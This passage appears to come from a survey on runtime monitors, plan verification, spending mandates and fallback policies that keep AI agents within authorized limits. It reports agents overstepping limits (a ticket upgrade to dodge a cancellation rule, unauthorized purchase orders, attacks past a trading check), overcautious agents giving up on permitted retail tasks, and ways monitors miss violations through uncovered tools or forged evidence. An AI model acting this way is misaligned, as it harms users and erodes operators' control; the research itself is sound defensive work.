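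Like a cap on distance, these methods also rule out useful novelty, and Cohen and colleagues accept that theirs limits how far an agent can surpass people. Ebtekar and Cohen try to give the agent more freedom. Their agent maximizes expected reward at nearly every step and has no KL limit. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of them in familiar conditions but still assigns some probability to the large loss in new situations. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of a random takeover is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step one million.

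The agent provably does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step eventually. Any sufficiently simple kind of event is also provably always brought about first by a mentor rather than the optimizing policy. The mentors have to know a safe action, but they don't have to recognize every dangerous one. The design is still theoretical because the agent plans with an incomputable Bayesian model of its environment.

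Handing over to a mentor less and less often is not always safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) formalizes the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout as the product of the chances at each step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of getting through all of them. The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that asks less and less often while becoming nearly as safe as the mentor, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

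## How is a language-model agent held to a plan or a spending mandate?

An airline's cancellation policy or a shopper's budget is already in writing, whereas nobody can fully observe what a trusted person would do in a new situation. An operator can turn a written policy or budget into rules that ordinary software checks. Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a particular function, such as looking up a booking or sending a payment. The software checks each request before the function runs and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

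He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that does this and also gives the agent a plan to follow. Some of its rules are contracts for a single tool. A payment, for instance, needs a positive amount and must return a confirmation number. Other rules cover the order and content of several calls, such as this one for an airline:

for every cancellation c, there is a check f such that f came before c, f and c concern the same reservation, and f found no flown flights

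A language model drafts the rules from the policy document, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

### One cancellation through Soteria

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. A simplified version of the policy allows this if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and hasn't flown any part of the trip.

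Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart in which each arrow is a tool call with a condition attached. The first draft looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours ago or less. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, checks every path through the plan. It finds one that reaches the cancellation without a check for flights already flown, so Soteria rejects the plan and tells the planner which rule failed. The planner then adds the missing step.

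Dafny also checks for dead ends. A plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for those over 24 hours would fail, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither. The planner gets eight retries, and if no plan passes every test, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. Plans pass much more often when the planner has ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without.

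The agent receives the verified plan as a worklist, a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, if a booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The worklist is only guidance, and the agent can still call any tool.

A separate monitor enforces the rules. If the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor adds the proposed cancellation to its record of completed calls and tests the rules on the extended record. Because the record has no earlier check for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. Once the agent has run that check and found no flown flights, this rule no longer blocks the cancellation. If a tool returns a result that breaks the tool's contract, such as a "cancelled" reservation that is still active, Soteria stops the task, because its proofs assume that the tools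 work as described.

Blocking calls can't enforce a requirement that the agent do something later, such as read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks for such requirements when it verifies the plan and again at the end of the task.

A strict mode allows only the calls that the plan permits at the current step. Suppose the customer also wants to see reservation RES456, and the agent tries to look it up just before the cancellation. With the worklist, the monitor approves the lookup because it breaks no rule, but strict mode blocks it because the plan permits only the cancellation at that point. Strict mode runs only fully verified plans and doesn't use the monitor. He and colleagues intend it for high-stakes work in which any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

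### Rules kept and tasks completed

He and colleagues tested the worklist and monitor on 207 tasks with four language models. The tasks covered airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files, documents and a computer terminal. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, first with the policy only in its prompt and then with Soteria:

| Tasks | Completed, policy in prompt | Completed without a violation, policy in prompt | Violations, policy in prompt | Completed with Soteria, no violations |
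|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | 90.4% |
| Files and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, but the researchers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules cover the whole policy. In one airline task, an agent without Soteria upgraded a ticket to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, but none of the published rules on cancelling or modifying a booking appears to forbid it.

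The completion rates are better evidence of a plan's value. On the retail tasks, Opus with only a prompt was often too cautious. It made the required change in 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one case it made 11 calls to identify the customer, the order and the products, then gave up instead of making the exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it made the required change every time. On the files and terminal tasks, however, both Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, if violations are ignored.

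Soteria's advantage over a monitor without a plan is uncertain for smaller models. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria completed 60 percent without a violation and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, completed 50 percent. Over five runs, with three planning retries instead of eight, the averages were 50.8 and 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about $0.32 to $0.80.

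In tests that added Soteria's parts one at a time, a plan in the agent's prompt did little to enforce the rules, even when the plan had been verified. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with a verified plan built from sub-plans. Only adding the monitor reduced the violations to zero.

### A norm learned from past runs

An operator who can't write down a plan can instead learn how the agent usually behaves. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses past runs to predict whether the agent is heading for an unsafe state. An expert first defines which states are unsafe. In the paper's household example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts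 how often one combination of facts follows another.

These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next turns it off 60 percent of the time, stays put 10 percent of the time and leaves 30 percent of the time. Once it has left, it returns in time in half the cases and breaks the limit in the other half. Let k be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, and a the probability once the robot is away. If turning off the stove ends the danger:

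k = 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × k + 0.3 × a

a = 0.5 × k + 0.5 × 0

The solution is k = 0.8 and a = 0.4. The operator chooses a threshold, and ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below it. At a threshold of 0.7, it intervenes once the robot has left the kitchen. At 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, which may prevent the robot from cooking at all.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two interventions on simulated household tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One intervention stopped the task, and the other added a warning to the agent's prompt:

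| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the same threshold, warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it did, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. The warning is only text, so the agent can ignore it.

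The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave some warning before every violation. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios, and was under a second in three of them. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but triggered false alarms on 75 percent of safe drives. At 0.7, every safe drive triggered a false alarm.

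### A written plan or a learned norm

ProbGuard raises no alarm over unusual behavior, such as a detour, if it leads to a state from which past runs usually ended safely, whereas Soteria's strict mode would block the detour. ProbGuard's learned norm also suits environments that nobody can plan for, such as traffic.

ProbGuard's main weakness is that its estimates are based on the agent's past behaviour, so they may be wrong after the operator switches to a new model, whereas Soteria's rules would still apply. The estimates are also rough. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, but they would need between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that a household estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition so that none has a probability of zero. If it has seen a state only once and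 four transitions are possible, the one it saw gets 40 percent and the other three get 20 percent each, so these percentages come mostly from the added counts.

A Markov chain also keeps no record of how the agent reached its current state. ProbGuard can account for whether an airline agent has already checked for flown flights only if the designer included that fact in the state. Soteria's monitor keeps the full record of calls, so it can look up whether the agent made that check.

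Such a record matters because a series of calls can break a rule even if each call looks acceptable. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organizes medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but a free-text note mentions ammunition. The aircraft then crosses the front line. A monitor can detect the violation only if it stores the marking, tracks the aircraft's position and processes the text of the note.

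One system tries each call on a copy of its world model and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. In simulations, an agent that didn't know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without this protection and in none with it. After a refusal, the agent still reached a permitted outcome about four times in five.

### When the limit drops out of the prompt

Many operators write their limits into the prompt. On a long task, the history can grow longer than the model can process, so the software around the agent replaces older parts with a summary. The summary tends to cover what the agent has done and what remains, and it can easily leave out the limits.

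Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens then. They ran five language models through simulated office and technical tasks in which an authorized way to finish was always available. They varied whether the agent's summary kept its limits, and whether the simulation offered an unauthorized action that would work. A run counted as a violation only if the agent actually changed something without permission. The table covers 1,200 runs in six kinds of work:

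| Agent's limits | No unauthorized action available | Unauthorized action available |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in context | 0% | 9.33% |
| Left out of the summary | 0% | 55.00% |

Urgent deadlines made less difference. When the limits were missing and an unauthorized action was available, urgency raised the violation rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent.

In ten other kinds of work, all with urgent goals, the agents committed violations in 62 percent of runs when their limits were missing. They committed none when the researchers restored the limits. The rate without limits ranged from 30 to 92 percent, depending on the model. In a purchasing task, agents placed a binding order without authority in 80 percent of runs. In four of these kinds of work, the violation rate was zero when agents had a summary that kept the limits and 87 percent when the summary dropped them.

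The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. It also doesn't show disobedience, because an agent can't disobey a limit it can't see. In one task, the summary still included the instruction to restore a service and the fact that an earlier version was available, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Installing the earlier version was reasonable given that information.

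Ying and colleagues recommend keeping limits in the context permanently while summarizing everything else. That would help, but agents sometimes broke limits they could see. In the first study, they did so in 9.33 percent of runs when they had the means. Opus broke the airline's rules 11 times in 50 tasks, even though its prompt contained the whole policy.

A limit in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but other instructions the model has read may push the other way. A monitor outside the model checks every call against its own copy of the rules, even if the agent has lost track of them. It makes the forbidden action unavailable, as in the left-hand column of the table. The zeros in that column follow from the experiment's design, since an agent can't commit a violation without the means to do so, and an enforced limit works for the same reason.

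A check outside the agent can still miss violations if it relies on another language model to interpret the rules. He and colleagues tested a language-model judge built with the NeMo Guardrails software. With Opus on the airline tasks, there were 11 violations with or without the judge, but it cut violations from 42 to 16 with GPT-5.4-mini on the files and terminal tasks.

The monitor also has to cover every way the agent can produce the same effect. If an agent can reach the airline's database through a general-purpose terminal, a check on the cancellation tool won't stop it from deleting a booking. Kekatos and colleagues found that their protection can fail when it doesn't cover all the tools or when someone can forge the evidence it reads.

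### Signed spending mandates

Payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, so a shop has little to rely on when an agent places the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, replaces the click with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. If anyone alters a mandate after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each has an open and a closed form. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, the user signs open mandates before leaving the session, and the agent can then shop alone. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that mandates also have a narrow scope and an expiry time. It addresses replay, in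 which someone presents a valid mandate again. If a mandate that caps one purchase at $120 works ten times, total spending can reach $1,200.

*Agents of Commerce*, which describes an earlier version of AP2, gives the example of a user who wants to buy a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The agent asks the user to approve a maximum price, a size and a color.

A top price is a hard limit, but it isn't tied to the market price. If the shoes normally cost $80 and the top price is $120, the agent can pay $119 without breaking the mandate. The user may also have chosen $120 because a shop displayed a false list price of $160. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) stresses that AP2's signatures don't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Similarly, the trader who lost $50 million on Aave signed an order whose minimum came from a ruinous quote.

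After a purchase, mandates and the signed receipts also provide evidence in disputes, for instance about whether the user authorized a price or the agent misunderstood the request. This evidence can help a user recover money only after the agent has spent it.

### Checks on trading agents

A mandate to buy one pair of shoes can be very specific, but a trading agent places many orders whose details nobody knows in advance. In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) propose placing a check between such an agent and a cryptocurrency exchange. The check treats every order as untrusted because a malicious message or add-on may have influenced the agent. It can allow an order, block it, or reduce it to the nearest order within the limits.

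In their example, the agent wants to buy a contract on Bitcoin with five times leverage, which means that borrowing multiplies its gains and losses by five. It also wants to commit 50 percent of its trading budget and to accept up to 0.8 percent slippage. The market is in turmoil, the add-on that suggested the trade has a poor record of origin, and a detector has raised an alarm about malicious instructions. The check multiplies its default leverage cap of 3 by a factor for each kind of risk:

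leverage cap = 3 × 1/3 (market) × 0.5 (trust) = 0.5

The software then raises the leverage to 1, the lowest it uses. It also cuts the commitment to 20 percent and the slippage to 0.3 percent, and makes the agent wait two minutes before the next order.

Reducing an order lets the agent trade within the cap, but the smaller order may not achieve its purpose. If the agent was selling contracts to offset another position, the smaller sale leaves part of that position exposed, as happened with Citigroup's partly cancelled basket.

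Borjigin and colleagues tested the check on three months of recorded Bitcoin and Ethereum prices from late 2025. The largest fall in the account's value from a peak was 46 percent without the check and 3 percent with it. Smaller positions would reduce such losses even if the check couldn't tell good orders from bad ones, so the smaller loss mostly shows that the caps took effect. In simulated attacks, the check never blocked a legitimate order, but 72.8 percent of attempts to exceed the agent's authority still succeeded, compared with 100 percent without the check. The results also call for caution because the test replayed past prices and three of the paper's five authors work for a trading company.

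### Agents that bargain

When the price is negotiable, an agent can overspend by agreeing to a deal its user can't afford. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tests nine language models, each bargaining as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. The test uses 50 products and gives the buyer one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $100 and a wholesale cost of $60, the budgets would be $120, $100, $80, $60 and $48.

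The lowest budget, $48, is the most revealing because the seller can't accept it without a loss, so two sensible agents should end the negotiation without a deal. A buyer that agrees to pay $65 has overspent, and a seller that accepts $48 has lost $12. An operator can prevent overspending with a payment tool that rejects any amount above the budget. Preventing the seller's loss requires a similar floor on the price it can accept.

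An agent can stay within its budget and still bargain badly. A buyer with $120 to spend could pay $119 for a product it could have bought for less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on contracts between firms and their suppliers, therefore compares agents with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given what it knows and how the other side behaves. The equilibrium provides reference values for when the two sides should agree, what kind of contract they should sign and how they should divide the gain. These values make it possible to distinguish an agent that gives too much to the other side from one that destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

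The equilibrium is a more demanding reference than a budget, and harder to enforce during a negotiation. To calculate it, the researchers specify what each side knows and what each outcome is worth to that side. A company whose agent bargains with a real supplier usually doesn't know the supplier's costs, so it can set a maximum price but can only estimate what a good bargain would be.

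## What should an agent do when no permitted action completes the task?

A budget stops an agent from agreeing to a bad deal, but it doesn't get the parts delivered. If the purchasing agent may pay at most 105 and the only offer is 107, it has to do something other than buy. It has seven kinds of fallback action to choose from:

| Fallback action | In the purchasing example | Safe when | Main risk |
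|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Buy nothing and report it | Nothing gets worse without the purchase | The production line stops |
| Move to the nearest permitted action | Bid 105 | A slightly different action still does the job | The supplier ignores the bid |
| Complete part | Buy only the boxes that cost 105 or less | Each box is useful alone | Half a job that helps nobody |
| Wait | Try again tomorrow | The stock outlasts the wait | The price rises further |
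| Replan | Look for another supplier | The search is harmless and has an end | Endless small changes |
| Ask a person | Send the offer to the manager | Someone answers in time | Silence |
| Hand over to a backup policy | Order through a standing contract | The backup can still cope | The handover comes too late |

Earlier sections describe several of these responses. A monitor refuses by blocking a tool call, an exchange waits by pausing trading, and the pessimistic imitator asks a person.

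The agent can often calculate how long it can wait. Suppose the factory uses 10 boxes a day and the standing contract delivers in five days, so the agent has to order through the contract by the time the stock falls to 50 boxes. With 60 boxes left, it can wait at most one more day for a cheaper offer.

### An order that only partly fits the limit

Suppose the company needs 100 boxes, and the market offers 60 at 103 and 40 at 107. The limit of 105 applies to each box. Financial exchanges have standard instructions for such orders, which Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *The good, the bad, and latency*, describe. Applied to the boxes, they give:

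| Instruction | Boxes bought now | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-til-cancel | 60 | 6,180 | A shortage of 40 boxes and an open order for them at up to 105 |
| Immediate-or-cancel | 60 | 6,180 | A shortage of 40 boxes |
| Fill-or-kill | 0 | 0 | A shortage of 100 boxes |

A market order, which has no price limit, would buy all 100 boxes for 10,460, an average of 104.60 per box, so a limit on the average price would have allowed the whole purchase.

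The open order is a commitment the agent has to track. If it finds 40 boxes elsewhere and forgets to cancel, the open order may still go through and leave the company with 140. Immediate-or-cancel and fill-or-kill orders avoid this error because they never stay open. An open order also lets sellers choose when to sell. They will accept a bid of 105 mainly once the boxes are worth less than that, which traders call adverse selection.

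An agent that cancels an order when it can't trade at a permitted price may leave the task undone more often in turbulent markets. Over a week in April 2023, Albers and colleagues sent more than 3.1 million tiny market orders for a Bitcoin futures contract to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. They used the price of each trade to work out whether an immediate-or-cancel order at the best quoted price would have gone through. About 1.35 percent would have failed because the price moved before the exchange processed the order. The hourly failure rate tended to rise with hourly volatility, with a correlation of 0.80.

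Most of the orders that failed would have made money. An order almost always went through if the price then moved against the trader, but it had a real chance of failing if the price moved in the trader's favour, and that chance grew with the size of the move.

A simple model in the paper explains why. When good news arrives, other buyers rush for the same offer and sellers withdraw it. If the trader, one rival buyer and the withdrawing seller each send a message, and the messages arrive in random order, the trader's arrives first and secures the offer a third of the time. Without news there is usually no rival and no withdrawal, so the order goes through.

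The pattern arises partly because the researchers measured the later gain from the price quoted before the order, and an order fails only if the price has already moved from there in the trader's favour. Even so, an agent that drops every purchase above its limit will miss purchases mainly when prices are rising, so a test that assumes every order succeeds will overstate its savings. The effect may be much larger or smaller for spare parts, since these price moves took place within a second or two.

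### All or nothing, and undoing half a job

Fill-or-kill suits a task whose parts are useless on their own. If the factory can't start a production run with fewer than 100 boxes, buying 60 only ties up money. Citigroup's hard limits instead removed the largest orders from a basket and let the rest proceed.

An exchange can guarantee all-or-nothing execution because it checks and carries out the whole order in one step. An agent that deals with several companies can't do this, but it can come close by asking each company to hold its offer and confirming only once they have all agreed. Even then, a company might back out after the agent has confirmed with the others.

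An agent that stops partway through an action needs compensating steps, which reverse or offset what it has already done. Suppose it pays a deposit of 500 on a machine and books freight for 300, then learns that installation would cost more than its limit allows. It cancels the freight for a fee of 50 and recovers 400 of the deposit. The company is 150 worse off than if the agent had never started, and the seller may have turned away another customer.

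The agent should therefore find out how to reverse each step before taking it, and leave the steps it can't reverse until last. Here it should have asked for the installation price before paying anything. The limits also have to allow actions that undo earlier steps. If the agent tries to resell 60 surplus boxes at 90, a rule against selling more than 5 percent below the reference price blocks the sale. The agent can then neither finish the job nor undo it, and a person has to step in.

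### Acting while recovery is still possible

In some tasks, an agent can never safely pause, so a trusted controller has to be ready to take over. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which let engineers try out a new controller on a running system. The untrusted controller acts until a monitor predicts that the trusted one will soon be unable to recover the system, at which point the trusted one takes over.

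Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its trusted controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half second, and an obstacle is 55 metres ahead:

- At a steady speed, the car covers 10 metres before the next check. That leaves 45 metres, which is enough to stop, so the monitor allows it.
- If the untrusted controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 46.2 metres to stop and has only 44.6, so the monitor doesn't allow it.

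At 49 metres, even holding a steady speed would leave too little room, so the trusted controller has to brake at once. It doesn't need to drive well, so engineers have to verify only the monitor and the brakes, and the untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) compares Simplex with two later designs. Shielding rejects or replaces single actions that would violate a formal safety rule. Predictive safety filters use a model of the system to adjust the proposed action until it satisfies the constraints.

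Many safety filters choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

chosen action = the permitted action u that minimizes ‖u − proposed action‖²

For the car at 55 metres, such a filter would reduce the acceleration from 3 to about 2.3, the most that still leaves room to stop. This works well when numerically close actions have similar effects, as with acceleration. A bid of 105 is close to 107, but a supplier who insists on 107 will reject it.

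The guarantee also depends on how much engineers know about the policy that takes over. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a backup policy from a fallback policy. A backup policy has a known set of safe states that it never leaves once inside, and it reaches that set from any recoverable state within a fixed time without breaking a constraint. Braking to a halt on an empty hard shoulder could be a backup policy. A fallback policy is only a candidate, which the software simulates for a short time and accepts if the simulation shows no violation. After a three-second simulation, the software could accept a swerve to the left even though the car would hit a wall in the fourth second.

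Engineers use fallback policies because they often can't find a provably safe set in advance, for instance when a robot's sensors are still discovering the obstacles around it. Kim and colleagues' filter simulates several fallback policies in parallel, scores each by how close it comes to breaking a constraint, and discards those that fail. From the rest, it picks the policy that leaves the widest range of permitted control inputs, then applies the permitted input closest to the one proposed. If no policy passes, it switches to a separate contingency control.

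Kim and colleagues report that their method was safer than the filters they compared it with in five simulation studies, with average computing times of milliseconds. They also ran it on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a drone. But unless the policies are true backups, finding a safe one now doesn't guarantee that there will be a safe one at the next step.

### A wrapper that limits the untrusted policy

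Unlike Simplex, which needs a monitor that can predict danger, the universal policy wrapper needs no model of the system. It is designed to reach a goal and stay there rather than to avoid danger. It combines a base policy, trained by reinforcement learning to score well, with a slower policy that reliably reaches the goal. Both versions of the paper call the slower policy a fallback, but they assume it has been proven to work, so it is closer to what Kim and colleagues call a backup.

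The wrapper decides between them with the base policy's critic, a network trained to estimate how much reward will follow from a state. Let v(s) be that estimate for the current state and v† the stored record, which starts at the estimate for the first state. The base policy acts if:

v(s) ≥ v† + ν

Here ν is a minimum improvement set by the designer. When the condition holds, v(s) becomes the new record. When it doesn't, the base policy still acts with probability p × λᵗ at step t, where p is at most 1 and λ is below 1. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The 2026 version also lets the designer choose states in which the fallback always acts. By default, these are the goal states.

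Suppose the record starts at −100, the estimate can never exceed 0, and ν is 10. Each improvement raises the record by at least 10, so the base policy can act because of an improvement at most 10 times. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, it acts by chance at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 times on average. So, with probability 1, the base policy eventually stops acting. The fallback then controls the system alone and reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in.

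The proof requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit, but not to be accurate. Malaniya and colleagues impose the limit by clipping the critic's output. The guarantee depends mostly on the fallback. If the fallback reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε from every possible state, then by the theorem the wrapped agent does too.

This assumption implies that the fallback is certain to succeed from every state. Suppose, for example, that its chance of success is at least 90 percent from every state. That chance would then stay at or above 90 percent throughout a failing run. But in a failing run, the chance of success has to shrink towards zero as the run continues, so failing runs have probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the base policy can wreck the car or spend money that nobody can recover.

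The basic theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal. If the fallback needs 50 uninterrupted steps and the base policy interrupts it 110 times, the agent could take up to 111 × 50 = 5,550 steps. Both versions use this kind of argument to bound the time, but they also assume that the fallback reduces the distance to the goal at a known rate and that the base policy acts only within a bounded region. The 2026 version requires that rate only for the average distance, so its bounds are looser.

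Bolychev and colleagues' tests show why a deadline matters. They set λ to 0.9999 and ran episodes of at most 1,000 steps, in which the wrapped agent had to balance a pendulum or swing up a pole on a cart. With p = 0.95, the wrapper could randomly let the base policy act up to 9,500 times on average, far more than an episode allows. The wrapped agent sometimes missed the goal when the base policy was poorly or partly trained. With p = 0, it reached the goal in every trial.

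Malaniya and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting in four simulated tasks. In the pendulum results below, the percentage after "wrapper" is the minimum average share of steps that the designer aimed to assign to the base policy at random. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Goal reached, poorly trained base | Return, poorly trained base | Goal reached, well-trained base | Return, well-trained base |
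|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100% | −373 | 100% | −373 |
| Wrapper, 0% | 100% | −372 | 100% | −215 |
| Wrapper, 10% | 100% | −376 | 100% | −203 |
| Wrapper, 50% | 72% | −675 | 100% | −220 |
| Wrapper, 95% | 2% | −1,051 | 84% | −306 |
| Base alone | 0% | −1,096 | 77% | −341 |

With a well-trained base policy, the cautious wrappers did better than either the base policy or the fallback alone. Across all four tasks, their return was significantly better than the fallback's in 23 of 24 comparisons. With a poorly trained base policy, it was better in one comparison and worse in 15.

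The guarantee doesn't cover constraints, and Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations of them. In one task, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface and lost reward for crossing a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained base policy, the wrapper at 10 percent reached the opening every time, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. A price limit does almost the reverse, since it caps the cost of every purchase but doesn't ensure that the company ever gets its parts.

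### Replacing a language model's unsafe proposal

Most guardrails for language-model agents only block actions. Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard also proposes an alternative. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and it reads the same text description of the situation as the agent.

The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on a margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total. Leaving out the discounting used in training, the value of an action is:

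value = min(margin after the action, best value available at the next step)

The value is therefore the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best from then on. Suppose an action leaves a car 8 metres from an obstacle. If the best continuation comes no closer than 2 metres, the value is 2. If every continuation ends in a crash, the value is negative, even though the car is still 8 metres away. ReGuard allows an action if its value is positive and otherwise substitutes one it rates as safer.

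In a driving simulation, the researchers first let each guardrail steer all the time. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, set to minimal thinking. A guardrail that knew the car's exact position did so in 85.2 percent. ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover, recognizing only 56 percent of the actions from which it would fail to do so.

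Three other language models all reached the goal more often with ReGuard than without it. A guardrail trained for comparison, modelled on LlamaGuard, classified actions as safe or unsafe and stopped the run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, which a real car can't do. It didn't help the agents reach the goal more often.

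Adding a good recovery policy to this guardrail barely helped, because the guardrail checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. It often raised the alarm too late for the car to recover. A monitor has to predict whether its own fallback can still recover, as in Simplex. ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback together.

The shopping results are less conclusive. ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight starting conditions, but so did GPT-4o without special training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in five.

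In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 44.9 percent of runs alone and in 64.2 percent with advice. When the researchers told the driver to listen only to urgent advice, the figures were 26.4 and 41.6 percent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre each time, so these results measure how persuasive its advice was.

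The method requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful, and many office tasks don't have one. Each guardrail also enforces one fixed safety rule.

### When nobody answers

Asking a person caused trouble in a system that people used every day, even though it seems the most cautious option. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe software assistants that managed meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. The assistants reached their users through handheld computers and mobile phones. Each one learned from examples which decisions to make itself and which to leave to its user.

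In the original version, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without knowing whether the user would come. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant decided on its own. After the limit passed, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

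A third assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else in the meeting.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps in advance, including what to do if nobody replies. They calculated the value of a sequence from the quality of each possible decision, the chance of a reply by each moment, and the harm caused by waiting. One of the steps can be to gain more time for the decision.

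Suppose an assistant has to tell colleagues whether its user is coming. The user's own answer is worth 100, and each minute of waiting costs 4. The user replies after five minutes with a probability of 60 percent. Otherwise no reply comes, and the colleagues lose 100. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes costs 5 but keeps nobody waiting, and the user replies in that time with a probability of 90 percent. The average value of each plan depends on how good the assistant's own decision would be:

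| Plan | Own decision worth 50 | Own decision worth −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 50 | −200 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 8 | 8 |
| Ask, then decide alone after five minutes | 60 | −40 |
| Postpone, ask, then decide alone after 15 minutes | 90 | 65 |

A time limit is better than waiting forever only if the decision the assistant makes when time runs out is tolerable. If that decision is likely to do serious damage, the five-minute limit is worse than waiting forever. Postponing is best in both columns because it has little downside and makes a reply much more likely.

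The researchers rebuilt the assistants to plan in this way and used them around the clock for months. They report that the assistants made sensible decisions throughout, often asking, postponing and asking again when a user didn't respond. Some users still wanted a guarantee, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions. A user could then forbid an assistant to cancel anything without consent, whatever it calculated.

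## How large should the allowance be, for one step and for many?

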